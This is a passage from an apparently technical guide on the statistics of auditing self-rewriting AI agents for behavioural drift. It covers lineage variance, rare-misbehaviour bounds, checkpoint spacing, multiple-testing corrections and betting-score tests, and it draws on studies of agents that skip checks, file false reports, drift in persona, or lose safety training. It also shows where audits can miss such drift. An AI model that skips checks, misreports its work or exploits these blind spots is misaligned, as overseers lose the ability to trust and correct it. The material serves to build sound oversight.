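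The two arms can also differ in size. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, show that when the arms have equal total variances but different intraclass correlations, the arm with the higher correlation should get more than half of the clusters. Control lineages may well vary less than lineages that rewrite their own instructions. If the controls' standard deviation were 2 points instead of 4, the invented team could save one lineage by using nine rewriting lineages and six controls instead of eight of each. The gain from unequal arms can be larger when one arm is much cheaper, and *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that the best ratio then depends on the relative costs.

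### How badly a pilot fixes the variance

All these results depend on the lineage variance, which a team usually has to estimate from a few lineages. In Li and Zhu's financial-agent audit, for example, attack success with SkillOpt changed by −7.4, +7.3 and +10.4 points in the three lineages, an average of 3.4 points with a standard deviation of 9.5. Each change compares an evolved agent with the unevolved agent in the same lineage, so the data are paired, and the multiplier is 7.85 instead of 15.7. Detecting a true average change of 3.4 points would require about 61 paired lineages (7.85 × 9.5²/3.4²).

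The estimate of 61 lineages is very uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only three values. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 5 to 60 points. The required number of lineages depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from 17 to about 2,400. The average change is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −20 to +27 points, so a team should instead plan for the smallest shift that would change its decision. Detecting a 5-point shift with the same standard deviation requires 29 paired lineages.

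A larger pilot helps, but slowly. Suppose that lineage scores in a pilot of the invented audit have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which is the correct value with five episodes per scenario. The team would calculate 12 lineages per arm for a 5-point shift. The next table shows which values the pilot leaves open:

| Lineages in the pilot | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Lineages per arm this implies |
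| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.2 to 27 points | 4 to 447 |
| 5 | 2.5 to 12 | 5 to 94 |
| 10 | 2.9 to 7.7 | 6 to 38 |
| 20 | 3.2 to 6.2 | 7 to 25 |
| 30 | 3.4 to 5.7 | 8 to 21 |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. That is a sensible start, but it is too small to show whether the study needs 6 lineages per arm or 38. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises calculating the sample size from a pilot and then adding a margin. One way to set the margin is to plan with a standard deviation high enough that, judging from the pilot, the true value has only a 20% chance of exceeding it. In the example, this raises the plan from 12 lineages per arm to 19 after a pilot of ten lineages, and to 51 after a pilot of three.

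A team can also choose a plausible range before it has any data and plan for the worst value in it. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* calls this a maximin design. If the standard deviation between lineages could be from 2 to 6 points, the team would plan for 6 and make 24 lineages per arm. If the true value is 2, about five lineages would be enough and the rest are wasted, but making too few is usually worse because the team then has an expensive audit with no clear result.

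The remaining option is an internal pilot, in which the team estimates the variance partway through the study and adjusts the sample size. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* says the practice is uncommon in clustered trials, partly because nobody knows how early an estimate of the intraclass correlation becomes stable. It is more attractive for agents because the team can create another lineage from the saved starting state at any time. The team should base the adjustment on the spread within each arm, without looking at the difference between arms. Adding lineages until that difference looks significant would produce too many false alarms.

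### Simulating the audit before running it

The formulas assume normal distributions and equal variances in the two arms, and they describe one particular test. Simulation avoids these restrictions, and for the invented audit it takes only a few lines of code:

1. Draw a misbehaviour rate for each of the 100 scenarios, with an average of 20% and a variance of 0.06.
2. Draw a deviation for each lineage, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and add 5 points for the lineages that rewrite their instructions. Work on a scale that keeps all rates between 0% and 100%.
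3. Generate five yes-or-no results for every scenario in every lineage.
4. Analyse these results with the exact test planned for the real data, and record whether it finds a difference.
5. Repeat everything 2,000 times.

The share of repetitions with a significant result estimates the power, with a standard error of about 0.9 points when the power is near 80%. Running the same program without the 5-point shift estimates the false-alarm rate, which should be about 5%. The team should repeat both for several assumptions about the variances, because the power may change a lot. With 12 lineages per arm, a t-test has a power of more than 99% if the standard deviation between lineages is 2 points, about 79% if it is 4, and about 48% if it is 6.

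A team should simulate every result it plans to report, including results for small parts of the audit. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) did this for experiments on persuasion, deception and coercion between agents. Its main estimates, which combine several environments and 18 pairs of models, can detect effects of 2 to 3 points. A single combination of models and environment has only 40 observations and can't detect effects below 40 points, so the paper draws its conclusions from the combined estimates. In the invented audit, 12 lineages per arm likewise provide only 60 episodes per arm for a single scenario, so the minimum detectable change from a 20% rate is at least 20 points.

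#### Planting effects in real data

Teams that already have real runs can use them in place of simulated ones. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) took twelve runs of an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of six. In one group, it made a random set of attacks fail in every run to simulate a defence. A randomisation test on all twelve runs detected a planted effect of 3 points every time and one of 2 points 74.5% of the time. McNemar's test on one run per group detected the 3-point effect only 29.5% of the time and the 2-point effect 12.8% of the time. A stricter test, designed for a stronger guarantee, never attributed a planted effect of up to 10 points to the defence. All the splits came from the same twelve runs, so these percentages only illustrate the method, but they show how much power depends on the choice of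 test as well as on the sample.

The same work checked the noise by comparing runs of an unchanged agent. The variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce when one global random seed governed a whole run, and 0.9 times when each case had its own seed. Sharing a seed evidently made the cases' errors correlated, which the term episode variance/(S × R) doesn't allow for. In the invented audit, a ratio of 1.7 would raise the requirement only from 12 lineages per arm to 13, because episode noise is the smaller part of the variance. It would matter much more in a comparison of two saved checkpoints.

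### Rare behaviours

The most serious misconduct may happen in one episode in a thousand or never. If an agent has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen error rate α and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, use this limit in their Discovery Certification Protocol. The protocol tests whether fresh AI agents can match a research result without the experimental history that led to it. To certify a result, its auditors need enough failed attempts to show that the success rate is below 5%, and at the 1% level this takes 90. An audit of misbehaviour can use the same numbers:

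| Rate to exclude | Clean episodes at the 5% level | Clean episodes at the 1% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These are the smallest samples that can exclude a rate, and they work only if no case turns up. An agent with a true rate of 1%, far below the 5% limit, would still misbehave at least once in 90 episodes about 60% of the time. Ning and colleagues note that extra episodes tighten the limit but also make auditors more likely to find a case, and in their protocol a single valid success refutes the claim. A team auditing for a limit of 5% can instead allow a few cases and use a larger sample, as long as it fixes the rule in advance.

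Detecting a rise in a rare behaviour takes many more episodes than excluding a high rate. For independent episodes at two checkpoints, the number needed per checkpoint is 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the behaviour before and after the change. A rise from 20% to 25% requires about 1,100 episodes per checkpoint, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% requires about 7,800. In those 7,800 episodes, the team would expect about 8 cases before the change and 23 after it. With so few cases the normal approximation is rough, so the team should check the plan by simulation. Scenarios that strongly invite the behaviour raise its rate and reduce the number of episodes needed, but the change in those scenarios may differ from the change in ordinary work.

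#### Clean episodes and clean lineages

Variation between lineages still matters when the behaviour is rare, and it may matter even more. Suppose one lineage in ten picks up a rule that makes the agent misbehave in half of its episodes, while the other nine never misbehave. The average rate for the process is then 5%. A team that audits one lineage will see a clean result nine times out of ten, whether it runs 90 episodes or 90,000. Ninety clean episodes are enough to rule out a 5% rate for that checkpoint in situations like those tested, but they provide very little evidence about the average rate for the process.

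To put an upper bound on the share of lineages that go bad, the team has to count lineages in the formula instead of episodes. Ruling out a share of 10% or more at the 1% level takes 44 clean lineages, each with enough episodes to reveal the problem if it is there. With three clean lineages, the share could still be as high as 63% at the 5% level.

Variation between lineages also raises the number of episodes needed to detect a change in the average rate. Suppose the rates average 0.1% in control lineages and 0.3% in rewriting lineages, and the standard deviation between lineages in each arm equals that arm's average. The team would need 20 lineages per arm even with unlimited episodes from each lineage. With 40 lineages per arm, it would need about 385 episodes from each lineage. That is roughly 15,400 episodes per arm, twice as many as a comparison of two fixed checkpoints would need.

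## Measuring drift over a series of checkpoints

Comparing the first and last checkpoints shows only whether behaviour changed. The checkpoints in between can show when the change began, whether it is continuing, and whether it had a direction. The appropriate calculation depends on the shape of the drift.

### Four shapes of drift

Suppose the invented agent's misbehaviour rate rises from 20% to 25% over its ten rewrites. The rate might jump at a single rewrite, because the agent adopts a rule that skips a check, or it might climb by half a percentage point per rewrite. It might stay level until the instructions grow so long that the agent starts to overlook the older rules, and then climb quickly. Or each rewrite might raise or lower the rate at random, in which case this lineage could have ended higher by chance.

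| Shape | Estimate | What the estimate measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step | Final difference | How much worse the agent is after the step |
| Steady slope | Slope | Change per rewrite |
| Threshold, then rapid change | Change point | The rewrite at which the rise began |
| Random wandering | Area under the curve, compared across lineages | Total extra misbehaviour, whatever path each lineage took |

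The area under the curve adds up the excess over the starting rate at every checkpoint. Suppose each version of the agent handles 1,000 tasks before the next rewrite. A 5-point step at the second rewrite then causes 450 extra false reports by the end of the series, while the same step at the ninth causes 100, even though the final difference is 5 points in both cases.

If the team knows in advance when a step might come, for instance because it switches on a memory at the seventh rewrite, it can compare the average of all the scores before that point with the average of all the scores after. In the invented audit, with the 100 scenarios as the whole target, this cuts the standard error of the difference from 2.0 points to 0.9. Fitting a straight line to a step is a mistake because it can misstate the step's size. For a 5-point step, the line would show a total rise of 2.3 to 6.8 points, depending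 on when the step happened.

### How precisely a series fixes a slope

The ordinary fitted line has a slope with

variance of the slope = error variance / sum of (t − average t)²

where t is the position of each checkpoint, counted in rewrites. Checkpoints far from the middle of the series therefore contribute most. For K evenly spaced checkpoints over a fixed span, the variance of the total change along the line is 12(K − 1)/(K(K + 1)) times the error variance of one score. In the invented audit, one score has a standard error of 1.4 points for these 100 scenarios, which gives:

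| Checkpoints | Variance of the total change, in units of one score's variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 1.3 |

The third checkpoint adds nothing because it sits exactly in the middle, where its weight is zero. Ten checkpoints halve the variance, but they take five times as many episodes as two. These results assume independent errors, which is reasonable for episode noise but not for the errors of a faulty judge that scored several neighbouring checkpoints.

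A middle checkpoint can still show that the drift isn't linear. The team compares the middle checkpoint's score with the average of the two end scores, and the difference has a standard error of 1.7 points. A 5-point step on either side of the middle would produce a difference of 2.5 points, which the team would detect only about 30% of the time.

A slope can summarise a series very badly. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) updated a customer-service agent's instructions after each of ten batches of telecom tasks. They compared three updating methods, with five independent lineages for each, and tested the starting state and checkpoints 6, 8 and 10 on the same 66 tasks. The score was the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts. One method stored the rules in a graph but didn't check them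 for contradictions or repetition. Its average score rose from 9.1% at the start to 45.8% at checkpoint 6, then fell to 30.3% at checkpoint 8 and 24.8% at checkpoint 10.

A straight line fitted to these four scores rises by 19 points over the ten updates, although the agent lost 21 points over the last four. The peak is at update 6, which is the average of 0, 6, 8 and 10, so the slope would be the same even if the agent had scored 0% there.

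A team that is sure drift is linear can measure it most precisely by running all its episodes at the first and last checkpoints. Splitting the invented audit's 5,500 episodes between those two would give a standard error of 0.9 points for the change, compared with 1.3 when they are spread over eleven checkpoints. *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Slopes in Cluster Randomized Trials* finds a similar pattern in medical trials with six measurements over a fixed period, where power is slightly higher when the middle four all come early or all come late than when they are evenly spaced.

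### When closely spaced checkpoints are worth their cost

Closely spaced checkpoints help show when behaviour changed. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, originally had only two measurements before the session's first compaction at step 1,338, one at step 100 and one at step 1,300. These were too far apart to show when drift began, so *ContextEcho* also measured four Claude models at eight positions up to step 1,500, spaced more closely early in the session. At each position, it compared the real session with a control session of filler text.

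To locate a change point, the team tries every possible position, fits the scores before and after it separately, and keeps the position that leaves the smallest squared error. Trying many positions also gives chance more opportunities to produce an apparent break. An impression from a chart is weaker evidence still, as a claim about tipping points shows. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents growing experience of easy mathematics problems that they could solve without a coding tool, and then tested whether they still used the tool on hard ones:

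| Easy problems seen | Qwen3-4B | Trained with DPO | Trained with GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% |

DPO and GRPO are training methods, used here to encourage the model to use the tool. Han and colleagues describe a tipping point and place the sharpest drop between the second and third rounds. In their figures, the largest drop comes between the first and second rounds for two of the models and in the first round for the third. The GRPO model's tool use falls fastest at the start and more slowly later, the opposite of what a threshold would produce. The decline is large in all three models, but Han and colleagues report only one percentage per model and round, without error bars, so we can't tell whether the sharpest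 drop would come at the same point if the experiment were repeated.

Averaging over lineages can also hide a threshold. If ten lineages each jump by 5 points, but each at a different one of ten rewrites, their average climbs by half a point at each rewrite. The team should plot every lineage separately before averaging them.

If the team saves every checkpoint, it can postpone most of the auditing. It can audit only the first and last, and if they differ, audit the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. For ten rewrites, this search needs at most four more checkpoints. In the invented audit, the search for a 5-point step would pick the wrong half about 4% of the time at each stage, if the team knew the rates at the two ends exactly. The method assumes a single lasting change. If behaviour got worse and then recovered, the first and last checkpoints would look the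 same and the search would never start.

### Random wandering

Suppose each rewrite shifts the invented agent's true rate by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of earlier rewrites. The variances of independent steps add up, so after ten steps the variance is 10 square points and the standard deviation is √10, or 3.2 points. Statisticians call this a random walk. The process has no average drift, yet about one lineage in 18 ends at 25% or higher. A company with a thousand customers would have more than fifty such agents. (The 4-point spread in the main example would correspond to steps of about 1.3 points.)

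A single lineage of this kind can easily appear to show a trend, because every checkpoint inherits the steps before it and the series moves smoothly. If the team fits a line to all eleven checkpoints and calculates the standard error from episode noise alone, the slope is significant in 46% of lineages, and running more episodes would raise that share.

The fitted rise in such a lineage reflects a real difference in behaviour between the first agent and the last. But it is a mistake to extend the line, because the next ten rewrites are as likely to lower the rate as to raise it. The same is true of the rewrites in a new lineage.

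Auditing several lineages can help distinguish wandering from steady slopes that differ between lineages. If the slopes are steady, a lineage that rises in the first half of the series tends to rise in the second half too, whereas under wandering the two changes are unrelated. The team should audit the middle checkpoint twice and use one result for each half, because a lucky score shared by both halves would make one change look too small and the other too large. If steady slopes produced the 4-point spread in the invented audit, the two changes would have a correlation of about 0.58. Detecting that correlation would take about 22 lineages, so most teams won't be able to tell the two patterns apart.

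### Average slope and lineage slopes

A mixed-effects model separates the slope of the process from the slopes of individual lineages. For a lineage at rewrite t, it has the form

score = a + (b + B) × t + error

where a is the starting rate, b is the average slope, and B is the amount by which this lineage's slope differs from the average. The same a and b apply to every lineage (the fixed effects), while each lineage draws its own B from a distribution with an average of zero (the random effect). The model estimates b and the variance of B together.

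Medical trials usually add a second random effect, because patients start at different levels. Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, plan trials with that fuller model. Agents that start from one saved state don't need it. With n lineages, the average slope has

variance = (variance of B + error variance / sum of (t − average t)²) / n

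Extra checkpoints and episodes reduce only the second term in the brackets. The next table applies this to the invented audit, assuming that steady slopes cause the 4-point spread and that the team audits the starting state afresh for every lineage:

| Design | Episodes | Standard error of the average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 lineages, first and last checkpoints | 3,000 | 2.6 points |
| 3 lineages, all eleven checkpoints | 16,500 | 2.4 |
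| 4 lineages, first and last checkpoints | 4,000 | 2.2 |
| 12 lineages, first and last checkpoints | 12,000 | 1.3 |

Adding a fourth lineage improves the estimate more than adding nine checkpoints to each of the three lineages. In a comparison with control lineages, auditing all eleven checkpoints instead of only the last would reduce the number of lineages needed per arm from 12 to 11 at best.

Leaving B out of the model is another form of pseudoreplication. With three lineages and eleven checkpoints, a standard error based on episode noise alone would be 0.8 points instead of 2.4, and a process with no average drift would appear to drift 53% of the time. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation between seeds of 0.015 to 0.079 in a pilot on self-modifying agents. With 500 episodes per lineage, that would mean a design effect of 8 to 40.

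When every lineage has the same checkpoints, the team can get the same answer as the mixed model without special software by fitting a line to each lineage and running a t-test on the slopes. The mixed model becomes more useful when some checkpoints are missing. It also gives better estimates for single lineages by pulling each fitted slope towards the average, since part of an extreme result is probably noise. If the average rise is 5 points and one lineage's line rises by 11, the model's estimate for that lineage is 10.4 points with eleven checkpoints and 9.8 with two.

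Hsu and Lu test their results by lineage, and their figures show both kinds of variation. With their main method, which checks the rules, the five lineages changed by +15.2, −3.1, +7.6, +19.7 and +25.7 points between checkpoints 6 and 10. The average gain was 13.0 points (p = 0.06), with a standard deviation of 11.2. They also evaluated one checkpoint three times and found a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If every evaluation were that noisy, noise would account for about half the variance of the changes, and the lineages' true changes would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. But three evaluations are very few. With the method that kept its rules as plain text, the changes had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points, less than the 7.8 that such noise alone would produce. The noise level Hsu and Lu measured may therefore not hold for agents with low scores.

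A team can plan a study of slopes using the variances from a pilot. Zhao and Edland show how to do this even if the pilot had a different number and spacing of measurements, and their formulas allow for patients who drop out. *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* describes a software command for the same purpose. The command assumes that the outcome changes at a constant rate, which a pilot with only two checkpoints can't test.

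Even a correct average slope may describe few of the individual cases. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) had a model revise its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles and measured how far the answers moved from the original goal. The average slope was upwards, but drift rose in only 68 tasks and was flat or falling in the other 121. This example is only an illustration, because the slopes are for tasks rather than independent lineages and the paper gives incompatible figures for how many tasks converged (27.5% and 91.5%).

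### Four lines of public models

Successive public releases of a model also form a series. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of each of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. All 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety, in three prompt wordings. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 points from one generation to the next.

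An average of absolute changes is above zero even if nothing has changed, because noise in either direction adds to it. Fan and colleagues therefore simulated a reference without drift. For each line, test and wording, they pooled the correct answers of the three generations into a single rate and used it to draw new random results for each generation. The average change over 5,000 simulations was 2.22 points, so the observed figure is 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats the three wordings as independent. If they always produced the same answers, the reference would rise to about 3.8 points, still less than half the observed figure.

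Their published scores also show how much of the movement had a direction:

| Line | Average change, ignoring direction | Average change, with its sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yi | 8.6 points | +7.3 points |
| Qwen | 11.3 | −3.2 |
| Mistral | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Gemma | 8.3 | +4.0 |
| All four | 8.0 | +2.3 |

Only Yi improved fairly consistently, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines. Qwen's score on the bias test BBQ went from 40.7% to 65.0% and back down to 43.0%, so comparing only the first and third generations would show a change of 2.3 points and miss two changes of more than 20 points.

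This comparison is observational, so it can't show what caused the changes. The generations differ in training data and methods, and some also differ in size, with no control line to separate these causes. Both changes within a line are calculated from the middle generation's score, so an unusually high score there creates a rise and then a fall. Fan and colleagues saved only totals, which rules out a paired analysis of the questions. Four of the five tests were modified versions, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues conclude only that a score for one release shouldn't be carried over to the next without a new test, which the data support whatever caused the changes.

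### One run with 101 iterations

The closest real counterpart to the invented audit is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), a study of models that rewrite their own instructions. It tested six models under three kinds of directive, with three independent runs of each combination, or 54 runs in total. The directive told the model to improve itself, told it to make itself happier, or gave it no particular goal. Each run began with empty instructions. The model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either saved it or declared that no further change was needed.

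Both Claude models stopped on their own in all nine of their runs, usually within three iterations. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine. The limit was normally 20 iterations, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 to see whether it would stop, and it didn't. About 30% of the distinct words in its instructions were new at each iteration, while the length settled at 200 to 300 words.

These 101 versions count as one repetition, because the model wrote each one by revising the one before. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) likewise counts a run of interacting agents as one unit, because the agents share a history. The long run also supplied 101 of the 243 versions GPT-4o saved, so pooling all 243 would give that run 42% of the weight. In several analyses, Stroganov avoids this by calculating a rate within each run before averaging over runs.

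An agent's instructions can change in wording without changing its behaviour. For 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites, Stroganov generated one answer with the old instructions and one with the new, and had the same model choose the better answer without knowing which was which. In all 20 comparisons, the model's choice changed when the order of the answers was swapped. This is good evidence that single rewrites made no large difference, but weak evidence against slow drift, because each comparison covered only one rewrite and one answer per side, and a judge swayed by order will miss small differences. Stroganov acknowledges that the study didn't compare early and late instructions on a standard benchmark, but a team could still do so with the saved versions.

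Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss changes that recur in a cycle, as happened in one of the Gemini-3 Pro runs. Under the happiness directive, the model kept switching personas and returning to earlier ones. It was a "Gardener" or "Cultivator" at iterations 5, 11, 15 and 20, and something else in between. An audit at iterations 5, 15 and 20 would have found the same persona each time and suggested that the agent was stable. Uneven spacing, or a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, makes such a coincidence less likely.

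Runs that stop early also complicate the average, because the runs still changing at iteration 15 may differ from the rest in other ways. A patient who leaves a medical trial has unknown later results, but an agent that stops rewriting its instructions keeps the last version, so the team can carry its last score forward to later checkpoints if nothing else about the agent changes. This doesn't work for runs cut off by an outside limit, such as the three Grok-4 runs that ran out of context at iteration 18 or 19, because those agents might have kept changing.

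## Testing at every checkpoint without accumulating false alarms

A team that audits every checkpoint usually wants to test for a change at each one, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the agent never changes, ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Most audits also score more than one behaviour. A team that tracks 30 behaviours and compares ten later checkpoints with the first runs 300 tests, and would get 15 false alarms on average from an unchanged agent.

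### When every comparison uses the same first checkpoint

The tests in a repeated audit aren't independent, because each one subtracts the same first score. If the invented agent happens to behave unusually well in its first 500 episodes and the first score is 3 points too low, every later checkpoint will look about 3 points worse than it is. With equal numbers of episodes at all eleven checkpoints, the errors of any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 40% to 29% but doesn't change the expected number, so false alarms tend to occur together. One unlucky baseline can therefore produce three significant rises in a row, which are easily mistaken for a confirmed trend.

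Extra episodes at the first checkpoint make every comparison with it more precise. With n₀ episodes there and n at each of the ten later checkpoints, each difference has a variance proportional to 1/n₀ + 1/n, and the total number of episodes is n₀ + 10n. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when n₀ = √10 × n, so the first checkpoint should have about 3.2 times as many episodes as each later one. In the invented audit, running 15 episodes per scenario at the first checkpoint and four at each later one takes 5,500 episodes, the same total as running five at every checkpoint. The standard error of each comparison falls from 2.0 points to 1.8, and the correlation between comparisons falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the team spreads the extra episodes over the later audit dates, they also serve as the frozen-agent control.

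### What each correction guarantees

The usual remedies offer different guarantees, and most reduce statistical power. The table assumes a change that a single test would detect 80% of the time.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One comparison chosen in advance | 5% risk of a false alarm in that comparison | 80% there, no formal claim about anything else |
| Holm's correction, 10 tests | 5% risk of any false alarm | 50% |
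| Holm's correction, 300 tests | 5% risk of any false alarm | 17% |
| False discovery rate, 300 tests of which 30 have real changes | On average, at most 5% of the reported changes are false | 39% |
| Error budget of 0.1% at each of nine checkpoints and 4.1% at the tenth | 5% risk of any false alarm | 31% at each early checkpoint, 78% at the last |

The easiest remedy is to choose one primary outcome in advance. The invented team might choose the change in false reports between the first and last checkpoints. It can still look at the other 299 comparisons, but should treat anything it finds as a lead to test on new episodes.

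Holm's correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The correction remains valid however the tests depend on each other, including when they share a baseline. Restoring 80% power takes 1.7 times as many episodes with ten tests and 2.7 times as many with 300. Dunnett's test, designed for comparisons with a shared control, uses the correlation between those comparisons, but with ten tests it raises power only from 50% to 53%.

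Controlling the false discovery rate suits a team that is screening many behaviours and will follow up whatever it finds. In the standard procedure, the team ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank j whose p-value is at most 0.05 × j/m, and reports every comparison up to that rank. In the example, the team would find about 12 of the 30 real changes and report a false one in roughly every second audit. With Holm's correction it would find five, and with no correction it would find 24 but also report 13 or 14 false ones. The guarantee applies to the whole list, not each entry, so including behaviours that obviously changed makes it easier for doubtful ones to be reported. The usual proof also requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, so the 5% guarantee is less certain when comparisons share a baseline.

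An error budget lets the team concentrate its statistical power at the checkpoint where it will make its decision, but the team must set each test's share of the budget before seeing any scores. A series with no planned end can allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at the first test, 1.25% at the second, and keep halving it, but power falls to 10% by the tenth test.

None of these corrections repairs a standard error that ignores differences between lineages.

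### Betting scores

Auditors often look at results as they come in and run another hundred episodes if those results are borderline. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that somebody who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing has changed.

A betting score, which statisticians call an e-process, keeps false alarms from accumulating. The score starts at 1, and after each episode the team multiplies it by a factor that depends on the result. The team fixes the rule for choosing the factor before seeing the result, and the rule must ensure that the score doesn't grow on average if there is no drift. The chance that the score *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α, just as a gambler who enters a fair casino with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding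 $20. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, and it may check the score as often as it likes.

For yes-or-no records, Zhou and colleagues' simplest score divides the probability of each result under the suspected rate by its probability under the acceptable rate. Suppose the invented team treats 20% as the known starting rate and bets on 25%. Each episode with misbehaviour multiplies the score by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and each episode without it by 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375. If the true rate is still 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375, which is exactly 1. Here is how four batches of 100 episodes might go:

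| Batch | Episodes with misbehaviour | Factor for the batch | Score so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 27 | 3.72 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.57 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 28 | 4.96 | 25.5 |

The score passes 20 during the fourth batch, so the team can stop there and report a rise. If the true rate is 25%, the score takes about 415 episodes on average to pass 20. A conventional one-sided test with a single look at the data needs about 420 episodes for 80% power. The betting test must be allowed to run to about 600 episodes for the same power, so an unlucky run can take longer than the conventional test.

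The example needs a new, randomly drawn scenario for every episode, because repeats of one scenario aren't independent. A badly chosen bet reduces the test's power. If the true rate is 22%, a score based on a bet of 25% tends to shrink and may never trigger the alarm, although the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

Even when a team may stop testing at any time, it can't choose scenarios based on the results so far and then report an average. To measure drift in an average, it needs scenarios that it fixed beforehand or draws at random. Zhou and colleagues note that results can't test average performance when auditors deliberately target weak spots. Their method instead tests whether *any* sufficiently large group of situations falls below a required standard, which is useful for finding failures and sometimes takes as few as 20 observations.

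#### More episodes or more checkpoints

While the team runs more episodes of one saved agent, the agent's rate stays the same, and the score collects evidence about that rate. If the team carries the score over to the next checkpoint, it is instead testing whether the rate was 20% at *every* checkpoint so far. An alarm then means that the rate was higher at some checkpoint, though not necessarily the latest one.

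A carried-over score also reacts slowly after a long period without change. After 500 episodes at an unchanged 20%, the score typically stands at about 0.03. If the rate then jumps to 25%, the score needs about 890 episodes on average to reach 20, compared with 415 without the earlier episodes. After five unchanged checkpoints, it needs about 2,800. The team can instead start a new score at each checkpoint and give each one a tenth of the error budget, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 200. Detecting the rise then takes about 730 episodes, however long the rate had been unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also build scores designed to detect a change partway through a series.

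### A test with a tolerance

In the worked example, the starting rate was known. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare two versions of a model directly, in work published at the ICLR conference in 2025. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each rating into a number between −½ and ½, so that the old and new versions get different numbers if their ratings differ. The betting score is then multiplied by

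(1 + φ(old rating) − φ(new rating)) / e^ε

If nothing has changed, the two φ terms cancel on average. The tolerance ε lets a team ignore small changes, because dividing by e^ε shrinks the score unless the two versions differ by more than ε.

With ε at zero, Richter and colleagues compared the toxicity of answers from three open models with that of answers from ten checkpoints of each model, produced by fine-tuning that removed its safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed Llama 3 checkpoints almost 80% of the time and detected larger changes sooner. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each model with itself under different random seeds.

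They also ran a conventional test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeating it after every 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of repetitions for two of the three models, while the betting test's highest rate for any model was 4.2%. But each model had only 24 repetitions, so 8.3% is two false alarms and 4.2% is one. With so small a difference, the experiment barely counts as evidence, and the case for the betting test rests on the mathematics.

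In the experiments with a tolerance, Llama 3 was fine-tuned on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity. Toxicity rose in all five cases. The most toxic version, tuned on code descriptions, stereotype detection and sentence rewriting, was more toxic than a model tuned to refuse less. With the tolerance ε set to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model under other sampling settings, the test detected all five changes in every repetition of 4,000 prompts. In a translation audit, ε was the distance between plain prompts and prompts with worked examples. The test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs. With larger versions of both models and a tolerance set the same way, it found no difference in 600 samples.

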